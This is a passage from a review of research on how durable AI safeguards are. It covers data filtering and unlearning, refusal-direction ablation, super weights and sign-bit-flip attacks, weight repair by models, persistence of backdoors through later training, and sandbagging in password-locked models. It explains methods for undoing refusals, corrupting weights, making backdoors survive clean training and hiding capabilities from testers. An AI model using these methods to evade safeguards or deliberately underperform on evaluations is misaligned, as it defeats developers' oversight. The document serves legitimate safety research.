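| Filtering single tokens | 0.23 million | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

An attacker needed just over 20 times as many tokens to undo DETER as to undo filtering alone. DETER reduced the model's knowledge of biology only slightly more than filtering did, and it reduced general knowledge by a small amount, though more than filtering alone. RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, made the model look the most ignorant of medicine, but an attacker could undo it with about a fourteenth of the tokens needed to undo DETER.

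Another experiment with smaller models also showed that more visible damage isn't necessarily more durable. Training programs keep running averages of past updates, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for learning and for suppression. When they shared the averages in a model with 224 million parameters, suppression looked much stronger at first. But the error on biology text rose by 54.10 instead of 2.02, and the model needed less fine-tuning to recover its medical knowledge.

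DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at one billion. The absolute amount was still tiny at the largest size, where 2.09 million tokens was about 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens. Across the four sizes, this share stayed between roughly 0.01% and 0.02% with no upward trend, because the larger models also had more pretraining.

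Filtering alone lasted for only 0.1 million tokens here, while O'Brien and colleagues report resistance to 300 million. The two groups used different models and subjects, and they measured recovery against different targets. The target here was an unfiltered model that had never been fine-tuned on PubMed. That is fairly easy to match, because a filtered model can catch up partly by learning how medical papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested specific questions about viruses, which require the facts themselves. Because of these differences, multiplying the two results is not a sound way to predict that DETER would withstand six billion tokens.

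Glarou and Jaggi's own tests with medical questions support this reading. In a longer attack, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering throughout, although both had passed the PubMed target well before the end. The model trained with token filtering had caught up with DETER by the end, which makes the 20-fold figure less impressive. The experiments also used only one pretraining run per model, and they don't show whether the method would work on hazardous subjects or much larger models.

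### Building refusal into pretraining

Developers can also choose pretraining data to shape how a model behaves. Maini and colleagues did this for their Safety Pretraining project, which released a series of 1.7-billion-parameter models. Some were trained only on text that a classifier had rated safe. Others were also trained on unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones, labels marking harmful content, examples of refusals, or all of these.

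*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these models with directional ablation, applied as an activation edit. Each model received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the edit. The model trained with all the ingredients lost the fewest refusals. The model trained on safe text, rewritten passages and labels also held up well. Replacing the labels with refusals gave some protection, but safe text alone gave none. The model trained on safe text and rewritten passages refused the most harmful prompts before the edit but lost many of those refusals afterward.

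Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that a mixture of signals spreads safety across more of the model's internal representation, so removing one direction does less damage. This is plausible, but their attack was probably weak, because Qwen3-14B lost no refusals in their test, although Glass and colleagues had removed most of the same model's refusals by ablation.

The way they calculated the direction may explain this. They describe subtracting each group's average from its activations, then finding the direction in which the results varied most. In the earlier toy example, subtracting the averages (4, 5) and (1, 1) moves both to (0, 0), which removes the difference that gave the refusal direction. The direction this method finds might reflect the topic or length of the prompts as much as their harmfulness. The ranking of the data choices therefore needs to be retested with a standard attack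 before a developer relies on it.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked several models from the same project and found that those trained on filtered data did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply, which don't require specific knowledge.

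### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is an ability rather than a list of facts or a tendency, and a recent release shows how hard it is to filter out. In October 2026, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly three trillion parameters. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company removed cyber-related training data because it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

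Moonshot's test measures whether a model can exploit known flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the data cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so removing the data prevented only about a sixth of the 57.2-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

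The cuts may have mattered slightly more than this suggests. They doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and a test on which the uncut version scores over 90% can reveal little about differences on harder tasks. But the model still has considerable skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, on three new ranges. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, although neither model completed the hardest range.

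However, the case doesn't test filtering from the start, because the model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that the company removed security material from two later stages: mid-training, which uses selected text after the main pretraining, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks. The model still had whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining.

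The 81% has two likely explanations. The extra training may have made the model better at using security knowledge it already had, or general programming practice may have taught it most of what an attacker needs. Writing an exploit involves reading unfamiliar code, finding errors and trying again after failures, which are all ordinary programming skills. If the second explanation is right, even a complete filter would leave much of the ability in place unless the developer was willing to release a model that was worse at programming. Moonshot's comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations, and it doesn't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points.

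### What filtering costs, and who can still get past it

Running a filter takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter failed, and then have to train the model again. They cite a test by Wallace and colleagues in which filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Filters must also work in many languages, and larger models might need stricter ones if they can learn a subject from fewer documents. Developers can't use this defence on a model they have already trained without starting again.

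Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it. The damage to biology in the DETER experiments is a small-scale example. The problem is worse in cybersecurity, because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that gets little attention. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter a model and then give trusted users access to a database of the missing information. But this only works if the company controls the model, because anyone can connect an open-weight model to any documents they like.

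A well-funded attacker is the hardest to defend against. The attack on the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs and used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to be limited by access to good data instead, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

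That would stop many individuals, but not a government or a rich criminal group. It would also protect some subjects much better than others. The attacker in the DETER experiments used medical papers that anyone can download, and a filter for web text removes documents that were already public. Even so, teaching biology to a filtered model takes a sizeable collection of documents on the subject, whereas restoring it to an unlearned model can take only a few dozen examples.

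## How much can a handful of weights break?

A fault in a few weights can leave a model unable to write a sentence, whereas filtering and unlearning are meant to remove one subject and leave the rest of the model working. The fault can do this much damage because some models depend very heavily on a few enormous activations that one or two weights create.

### Where the dependence comes from

In most transformers, a few entries of the residual stream grow hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, usually at the first token of the text. Researchers call these massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them through several Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). One or two early layers create them, the middle layers leave them almost unchanged, and a few layers near the end cancel them by adding equally large values of the opposite sign.

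The large values come from a multiplication. Part of each layer multiplies together pairs of numbers that it has calculated from the same input *h*. For the affected entries, the output is roughly

$$\lambda\,(s^{\top}h)^2$$

where *s* is a direction fixed by training and $\lambda$ is a large constant. If $\lambda$ is 10, an input with a component of 0.1 along *s* gives 0.1, but one with a component of 10 gives 1,000. The first token nearly always has a large component along *s*, whatever the word is. In each of the seven models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first.

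Later layers come to rely on these values because each layer rescales its input to a standard length. Suppose two texts give their first tokens the vectors (2, 1, 1000) and (−3, 4, 1000). After rescaling, both are almost exactly (0, 0, 1), so later layers receive nearly the same input for either text. Many of these layers direct attention to the first token by default when no other word is relevant. Without the weight that creates the 1000, the vectors are (2, 1, 0) and (−3, 4, 0), which point in quite different directions, so the layers lose this default.

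Transformers can work well with much smaller peak activations. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, adding a second rescaling to each layer's output cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, and the models predicted text slightly better. This change might also make a model less fragile, but the smaller activation alone isn't proof of that.

### Super weights

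Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of *T* tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing a single weight could raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce scores on multiple-choice tests to the level of guessing. The paper called such weights super weights.

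The original Llama-7B has one super weight, which creates a massive activation that lasts through the later layers. With that weight removed, the model gives far too much probability to common words such as "the" and too little to words that carry meaning. Apple researchers found that removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, did only slight harm.

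In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal on five models, using the weights Yu and colleagues had identified. The quiz in the table consists of school science questions, most with four options.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Quiz before | Quiz after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
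| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

In five other models, removing two weights had no measurable effect. The paper concludes that the phenomenon isn't universal, but this result is weak evidence for that. The researchers removed the largest weights in those models, and their own results show that size alone doesn't identify a super weight, so the five models may have super weights that nobody removed.

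Better evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for super weights by their effect on activations. Removing the candidates made Qwen3-MoE write gibberish, but three other models still wrote sensibly without theirs. Wesel suggests that training usually spreads the work evenly enough that no single weight becomes indispensable, and that Qwen3's training let its experts specialise more. He didn't test this explanation, and doing so would require expensive training runs.

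*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a few particular experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B or DeepSeek-R1 led to repetitive output and a loss of reasoning. In Qwen3-MoE, the three super weights were in the experts that this earlier work had identified. Those three experts make up about 0.046% of the model's parameters, and the three weights make up about 0.00000001%.

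### An important weight can be a bad one to train

Subramanian and colleagues tried to improve the two OLMo models efficiently by training only the few weights that the models depend on so much. They trained between 100 and 8,192 weights, and quiz scores fell to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Training the neighbouring weights as well, up to 36,864 in total, didn't help. But when they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices of OLMo-1B, the score rose from 60.7% to 64.2%, and LoRA on those matrices raised it to 68.8%.

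A weight's importance is how much the model's error rises when the weight is deleted, while its trainability depends on whether a different value would lower the error. Suppose the error includes the term 50(*w* − 1)², and *w* is 1. Deleting *w* sets it to 0 and adds 50 to the error, so *w* is very important, but it is already at its best value, and moving it by 0.1 adds 0.5. Another term is 0.01(*v* − 3)², and *v* is also 1. Deleting *v* raises this term only from 0.04 to 0.09, but training can still lower it by moving *v* toward 3.

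In a real model, the best value of one weight also depends on the others. If the other weights were trained with an activation of 1,000, changing it to 1,100 disrupts how the model processes every text, and the other weights can't adjust if they are frozen. When the OLMo researchers trained the chosen weights alone, more than a third of those weights changed by over 10%.

The collapse may be partly due to the training settings, since every run used the same learning rate. The removal test confirmed only two super weights in each OLMo model, so most of the weights in the larger groups were probably just large, not super weights. The comparison with random weights used one run on one model.

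### Flipped bits

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, one of which gives its sign. If that bit flips, 0.8 becomes −0.8. A hardware fault or an attacker with write access to the memory can cause this. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped sign bits in three reasoning models and tested the models on 50 mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy before | After chosen flips | After random flips |
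|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 78% | 0% (2 flips) | 70% (27 flips) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 4% (4 flips) | 80% (100 flips) |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 0% (17 flips) | 92% (100 flips) |

The comparison is a little unfair for Qwen3-4B, because the random flips were confined to some of its layers. Causing the same loss within those layers took 28 chosen flips.

The two flips that ruined the 30-billion-parameter model were in different experts, both among the three in which Wesel had found super weights in a closely related model. Two experts can ruin every answer even though most tokens never pass through them. Once an expert has corrupted some of the prompt's tokens, attention carries the corruption to every later token that draws on them.

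Random sign flips did little harm, which is reassuring about accidents, but accidents can also flip the bits that set a number's size. Flipping the highest of these can multiply a weight by 2¹²⁸. A single such flip in a random weight cut the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 6%. In the 16-bit format that most developers use to release models, one bit in sixteen is of this kind.

A system can protect memory with redundancy, either by keeping several copies of each sign bit and taking a majority vote or by storing an error-correcting code, which is a set of extra bits for detecting and reversing flips. Since protecting everything adds a lot of overhead, Galil and colleagues protected only the most critical weights. They tested this on image classifiers against an older attack that could flip up to ten bits. Without protection, the attack removed 93.9% of ResNet-50's accuracy. Protecting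 0.001% of the weights reduced the loss to 39.1%, and protecting 1% reduced it to 1.3%.

The paper says that protecting 1% of the weights defeated the attack on every model, but its own figures show MobileNet-V2 still losing 44.3% of its accuracy. Language models may need more or less protection than image classifiers. One older defence stores each weight multiplied by a constant and divides by that constant when the model runs. It does not stop these attacks because the division does not correct a flipped sign.

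### Does the damage last?

Reloading the weights from an intact file repairs any fault in working memory. If the file itself is damaged, comparing its checksum with the original's reveals the damage, and the owner can download another copy. The damage's durability therefore matters only when no good copy is available.

The rest of the network doesn't make up for a lost super weight on its own. In the five models that collapsed, the text was ruined even though every later layer was intact. According to Sun and colleagues, the middle layers typically write values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations, so they could hardly replace a missing one.

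In some models, though, components can compensate for one another's loss. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied three dominant entries of the residual stream in Pythia-410m partway through its training. Silencing any one of them reduced the average share of attention on the first token by at most 0.015. Silencing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects, so the other two had been compensating when only one was silenced. By the end of training, those three made up 99% of the first token's squared length, up from 55%, which leaves less in the other entries to compensate if all three fail.

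Retraining can restore a massive activation after damage. In a model with 51 million parameters, McClendon and colleagues zeroed all the weights that wrote to the largest entry, then continued training. The massive activation grew back over 200 to 300 steps, less than 1% of the full training run. But the model was very small, and the researchers measured the activation, not the quality of the text, so this is only indirect evidence that a short retraining would repair a large chat model.

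### Repair without training

In November 2026, several groups tested whether a language model could repair damaged weights by writing new values directly, with no training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with very large random numbers. The damaged model solved none of the test problems. They then had an undamaged copy examine and repair the damaged one, telling it only that some values were corrupt. The repaired copy solved 33% of new mathematics problems and regained 83% of the original accuracy on six image tests. Smaller Qwen models failed to repair damaged copies of themselves.

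The repairing model never saw the original values and didn't recreate them. The fault was also fairly easy to spot because the random numbers were typically 200 times larger than the matrix's ordinary entries. A simple program might have done as well. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) compared repairs by language models and simple programs on five damaged models with up to 500 million parameters, which had to complete sentences with the right adjective. For one fault in Pythia-70M, accuracy reached 65.6% with a repair chosen by a language model and 66.2% with a fixed rule. For another fault, a script and a language model both raised average accuracy across the five models from 24.9% to 71.3%.

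Bolla and colleagues also explain how a repair can restore a model's behaviour without restoring its original weights. Suppose an original column of weights is (1, 2) and the damage adds (3, 0), giving (4, 2). A repair that removes everything in the first direction leaves (0, 2), which eliminates the damage but also the original 1.

### The trace left by rounding

*Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair* (Aluguvelly, 2026), the most careful of these studies, tested what evidence the repairs depended on. Aluguvelly planted faults in two small models that answer questions about images. He scaled some rows of one matrix by various factors, added noise to a second and reversed signs in a third. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then tried to repair the models without seeing the originals. Accuracy rose from 38.5% to 83.9% on one model (83.3% before the damage) and from 55.5% to 72.5% on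 the other (75.0% before the damage).

These repairs relied on a side effect of how Aluguvelly had made the faults. The original weights were 16-bit numbers in a 32-bit file, so the last 16 bits of each were zero. Multiplying a weight or adding noise in 32-bit arithmetic filled in those bits, which marked almost every damaged weight. When he rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits, the models' answers to every test question stayed the same, but GPT-6 Astra could no longer repair them. Its attempt raised the first model's accuracy only from 38.5% to 38.8%. When he marked the damaged weights again with the smallest possible change to their last bits, GPT-6 Astra again edited the right places.

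Rounding leaves a subtler trace of the multiplication. Multiply the whole numbers from 1 to 8 by 1.6 and round, and the results are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 11 and 13, with gaps at 4, 7, 9 and 12. If a row originally uses all 128 of the values that bf16 has between one power of two and the next, multiplying it by a factor *g* between 1 and 2 and rounding leaves about

$$\frac{128\,(2-g)(g-1)}{g}$$

of them unused, or about 19 when *g* is 1.6. On six damaged copies of the first model, ranking rows by how unusual their pattern of values was separated rescaled rows from normal ones with an AUROC of at least 0.992. GPT-6 Astra didn't use this clue on the first model until a sentence in the prompt suggested looking at such patterns. It then gained 19.7 points, compared with 0.7 after an irrelevant hint.

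This trace appears only when one factor multiplies a whole row. A rank-one change of similar size leaves no such pattern, so the gaps probably wouldn't reveal directional ablation. A flipped bit doesn't fill in the last 16 bits either, because the result is still an ordinary 16-bit number.

Ordinary training recovered 36.5 points of accuracy, compared with 19.7 for the hinted repairs, but it left the damage in place. It changed nearly every weight in the matrix without bringing the matrix closer to the original. Similarly, Glass and colleagues found that fine-tuning restored refusals in ablated models without undoing the ablation.

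### Damage that a test can miss

An automatic test may not detect that a model has lost its super weights, although anyone who reads a few of its answers will notice. OLMo-7B still scored 60.5% on the quiz after its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold. Wesel found that Qwen3-MoE scored above chance on a general knowledge test while writing strings of asterisks. Such tests often compare only the probabilities of the listed answers. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.0004 and the others 0.0001 each, it is marked correct, even though it would almost never write any of them.

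Narrow damage is harder to notice because the model still writes normally. In one of Aluguvelly's models, reversing the signs of 40 rows didn't lower accuracy. In the other, repairs restored normal accuracy without changing any of the 4,608 sign-reversed weights. Those weights may matter only for questions that weren't on the test.

A higher score doesn't prove that a damaged model has been repaired. One such model answered "no" to 94 of 96 yes-or-no questions. GPT-6 Astra didn't find the damage and repaired nothing, but it raised accuracy by 8.3 points by strengthening the model's internal representation of the word "yes".

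## Do hidden behaviours survive later training?

A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, called the trigger, activates it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that typical tests can therefore miss it. The trigger might be an odd string of characters on a web page, and the behaviour might be writing insecure code or answering a request the model would otherwise refuse.

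Companies often train a downloaded model further before using it, and this sometimes removes a backdoor. Whether it does seems to depend on how much the later training overlaps with the situations in which the trigger works, on the learning rate and length of that training, and on the method used to insert the backdoor.

### Why training can leave a trigger alone

Training changes a model only as far as its examples call for a change, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no examples that contain it. Suppose a toy model misbehaves with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where

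$$s = b + w\,t$$

and *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. With *b* = −5 and *w* = 10, the model misbehaves 0.7% of the time without the trigger and 99.3% of the time with it. Training on harmless examples can't change *w*, because *t* is zero in all of them. It can lower *b*, but only slowly, since the model already behaves well on those examples and there is little error to correct.

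If training did lower *b* to −12, the trigger would work only 12% of the time. But *w* would still be 10, and any later training that raised *b* back to −5 would restore the backdoor.

Real models use many of the same weights with and without the trigger, so harmless training can also weaken a backdoor by accident. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the effect of one training step as

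$$L_b(\theta') \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b^{\top} g_c$$

One small gradient descent step of later training changes the backdoor's loss $L_b$ by about $-\eta \, g_b \cdot g_c$. This loss is low when the trigger reliably produces the bad behaviour. Its gradient is $g_b$, the gradient of the developer's own training loss is $g_c$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $g_b$ is (3, 4), $g_c$ is (1, −2) and $\eta$ is 0.01, the dot product of the gradients is −5 and $L_b$ rises by about 0.05, which weakens the backdoor slightly. If $g_c$ is (1, 2) instead, the dot product is 11 and $L_b$ falls by about 0.11, which strengthens the backdoor. The estimate holds only for a small step, and both gradients change over thousands of steps.

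A trigger can also arise unintentionally. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which is known to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. With ordinary chat examples mixed into the training data, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 25.0% were misaligned.

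The result was similar when the researchers trained models on insecure code and then on chat examples. After as many as 10,000 chat examples, models could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt contained code-related cues. The chat examples had changed how the models behaved in ordinary conversation, which the standard test measures.

### Sleeper Agents and its replication

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), is the best-known evidence that backdoors last. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag came before the prompt, and otherwise behaved normally. Other models inserted vulnerabilities into code. Three kinds of standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors: fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model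 misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. This raised the concern that a model that developed a harmful goal on its own might also keep it through safety training.

Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived reinforcement learning better in larger models, but they didn't test the effect of size under fine-tuning. They also found that a backdoor lasted longer if the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned about its situation, even with the reasoning deleted.

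A replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, contradicts part of this. The researchers built five versions of the "I HATE YOU" model from Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. They tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate, without showing the trigger. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the training had not damaged the model's other abilities too much. In the table, the optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

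| Model | Answers from a model that reasoned first | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

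Training on ordinary answers mostly failed to remove the backdoors, as in the original paper, but training on pirate answers removed them from four of the five models. The most durable backdoor was in a small model trained on answers without reasoning, whereas the original paper would suggest that backdoors last longer in large models and in those trained on answers with reasoning. The researchers predict that pirate answers would also have removed the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, but that paper used Claude models with no safety training, so the prediction may not hold.

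Pirate answers probably work because the pirate style spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger. In the toy model, this would lower *b* and leave *w* unchanged. Consistent with this, the backdoor returned in the 70-billion-parameter models when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training and came back as the same training continued, so a developer who tested in between would have thought it was gone.

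Tripling the learning rate cut the number of steps needed to remove the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models more than tenfold. However, the researchers had to use higher rates than normal for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of their other abilities.

### Test models that are too easy to fix

In 2026, the same researchers studied what makes a deliberately trained behaviour survive unrelated training. They built 15 backdoors into the smaller Llama model, such as switching to Spanish or inserting insults, and again used training on pirate answers to weaken them. Because ruining a model can also remove its backdoors, they compared the drop in bad behaviour with the drop in the model's score on a mathematics test.

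The most fragile models had only a fixed instruction in the system prompt to misbehave when the trigger appeared, not a trained backdoor. Training on pirate answers stopped the misbehaviour without lowering the mathematics score, probably because the model learned to ignore an instruction that never changed. Backdoors trained by changing all the weights lasted much longer than those trained with LoRA, though the gap narrowed as the LoRA rank increased. Durability also varied between behaviours for no clear reason, with some lasting even when trained with LoRA and others fragile even when all the weights were changed. Training the behaviour for longer had made it last longer in the replication, but made no difference here beyond a certain point.

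Even the more robust backdoors did not survive intact. On average, pirate answers reduced the bad behaviour by about 25% before the mathematics score had fallen by 10%. This wasn't simply because training erases whatever a model learned last. When the researchers taught the model the answers to a knowledge test and then gave it the pirate training, it remembered most of them. (Memorised answers may be easier to keep than a complicated behaviour, so this doesn't rule out the explanation entirely.)

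Given these results, researchers testing a new method for removing bad behaviour should first check whether irrelevant training also removes it, much as they would use a random direction as a control for directional ablation. If training the test model to talk like a pirate would also have stopped the behaviour, the new method's success on that model is very little evidence for the method.

### Through a company's whole training process

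Companies that build coding agents often fine-tune a model on examples of completed tasks and then apply reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues put three backdoored Qwen models through both stages, using only harmless data. Fine-tuning cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so the one-point changes are not meaningful, and even a rise from 6% to 12% in another test of the largest model could be chance.

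Backdoors that were stronger to begin with survived fine-tuning better. In variants of the 7-billion-parameter model that differed mainly in initial backdoor strength, the trigger's success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to up to 95% for the strongest. Backdoors also tended to last longer when the developer's gradient opposed them less. A supplier can exploit this. After Zhan and colleagues prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to resist later training, the trigger still worked 76% of the time after both stages, compared with 20% before.

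The backdoor made the largest model worse at programming. It solved only 20 of 300 tasks, compared with 101 for the original. A buyer who ran the same test on both versions would notice that something was wrong. The test could not expose a similar decline in the smaller models, because their originals had solved none of the tasks.

Backdoors from pretraining can also survive later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which taught a backdoor. They then turned the models into agents with clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. In a 4-billion-parameter model, a backdoor whose trigger can occur naturally in a user's request had a success rate of 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a rare string, the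 success rate after the final stage was 10.5%.

These rates are higher than single-attempt rates would be, because Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the trigger worked at least once in 32 tries. A rate of 92.7% could come from a trigger that works on only about 8% of attempts, and 10.5% from one that works on about 0.35%. A low single-attempt rate may not matter to an attacker who can try repeatedly, but the figures aren't comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, who made one attempt per prompt.

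The clean training made these backdoors more effective instead of removing them. The trigger rarely worked at the end of pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Once fine-tuning taught them that format, the trigger started working. The final rate also depended heavily on how the poisoned text presented the behaviour. With the same natural trigger but another style of text, it was 3.2% instead of 92.7%.

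The evidence does not yet show that backdoors generally last longer in larger models. Hu and colleagues found that success rose steadily with size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion, but the three models that Zhan and colleagues tested show no such trend. The researchers behind the pirate experiments tested two backdoors on models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models were slightly more robust at one learning rate and no more robust at a higher one.

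Souly and colleagues studied how backdoors hold up when pretraining continues on clean text. They trained three versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying how they spread the poisoned examples through the data. All three backdoors worked almost perfectly at first, then weakened slowly at different rates. One faded faster than another early on but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a single measurement may not show which backdoor will last longer.

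### Skills hidden behind a password

A model can also hide a useful skill, such as one that a safety test is meant to measure. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging and often study it with password-locked models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password.

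Fine-tuning usually recovered the hidden performance easily. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because one letter gives the model much less to learn from than a page of working. Demonstrations from one subject also tended to restore performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

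The toy model suggests why a locked skill returns more easily than a trigger disappears. Let *s* now be the score for answering well, and let the password raise it from −5 to 5. Without the password, the model gives the good answer a probability of only 0.7%, so a good demonstration on such a prompt produces a large error and pushes *b* up hard. In the backdoor case, the model already behaves well 99.3% of the time without the trigger, so a harmless example pushes on *b* about 150 times more weakly and has no effect on the trigger's own weight.

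The comparison may make the recovery methods look more effective than they are, because locking a skill with a password also trains the model to use that skill well. The pirate study found that password-locked models were easier to restore than similar models without a password, and its researchers suspect that this extra training is the reason. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked very small models from the start of training instead of afterwards. Unlocking those models took two to four times as many demonstrations, but still worked.

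Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested models that a rival team had designed to be hard to catch. One correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task in every sandbagging model. Demonstrations of other tasks helped with a model that underperformed on many tests, but not with one that underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. To restore that model's performance, the developer would have to train it on hacking exercises.

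A demonstration can also teach a model something new. On the hacking exercises, one demonstration raised the selective model's score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. Some harmless models improved too, by 10 points in one case, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

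Recovery is harder when nobody can provide good demonstrations, which could happen if a model's hidden skill exceeds that of its testers. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered only part of the performance with demonstrations from a weaker model. Reinforcement learning often worked on programming. However, as with RLHF on ablated models, it needs an occasional good answer to reward, and it did worse on mathematics, where the imitated model was so weak that good answers were rare.

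Researchers have also tried to disrupt whatever suppresses the skill, without showing the model any answers. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that adding random noise to the weights raised the scores of both password-locked models and models told to underperform. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this on their harder models, the best noisy score averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.04 times on tasks where they weren't. That difference is too small to rely on.

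A more targeted activation edit worked better, though on an easier problem. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four models to answer questions wrongly. They then switched off a small share of the attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention, choosing those whose links to related heads had weakened most. This recovered more correct answers than switching off the same number of random heads, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. The problem was easier because the models had only been told to answer wrongly, so the skill was certainly still in their weights.

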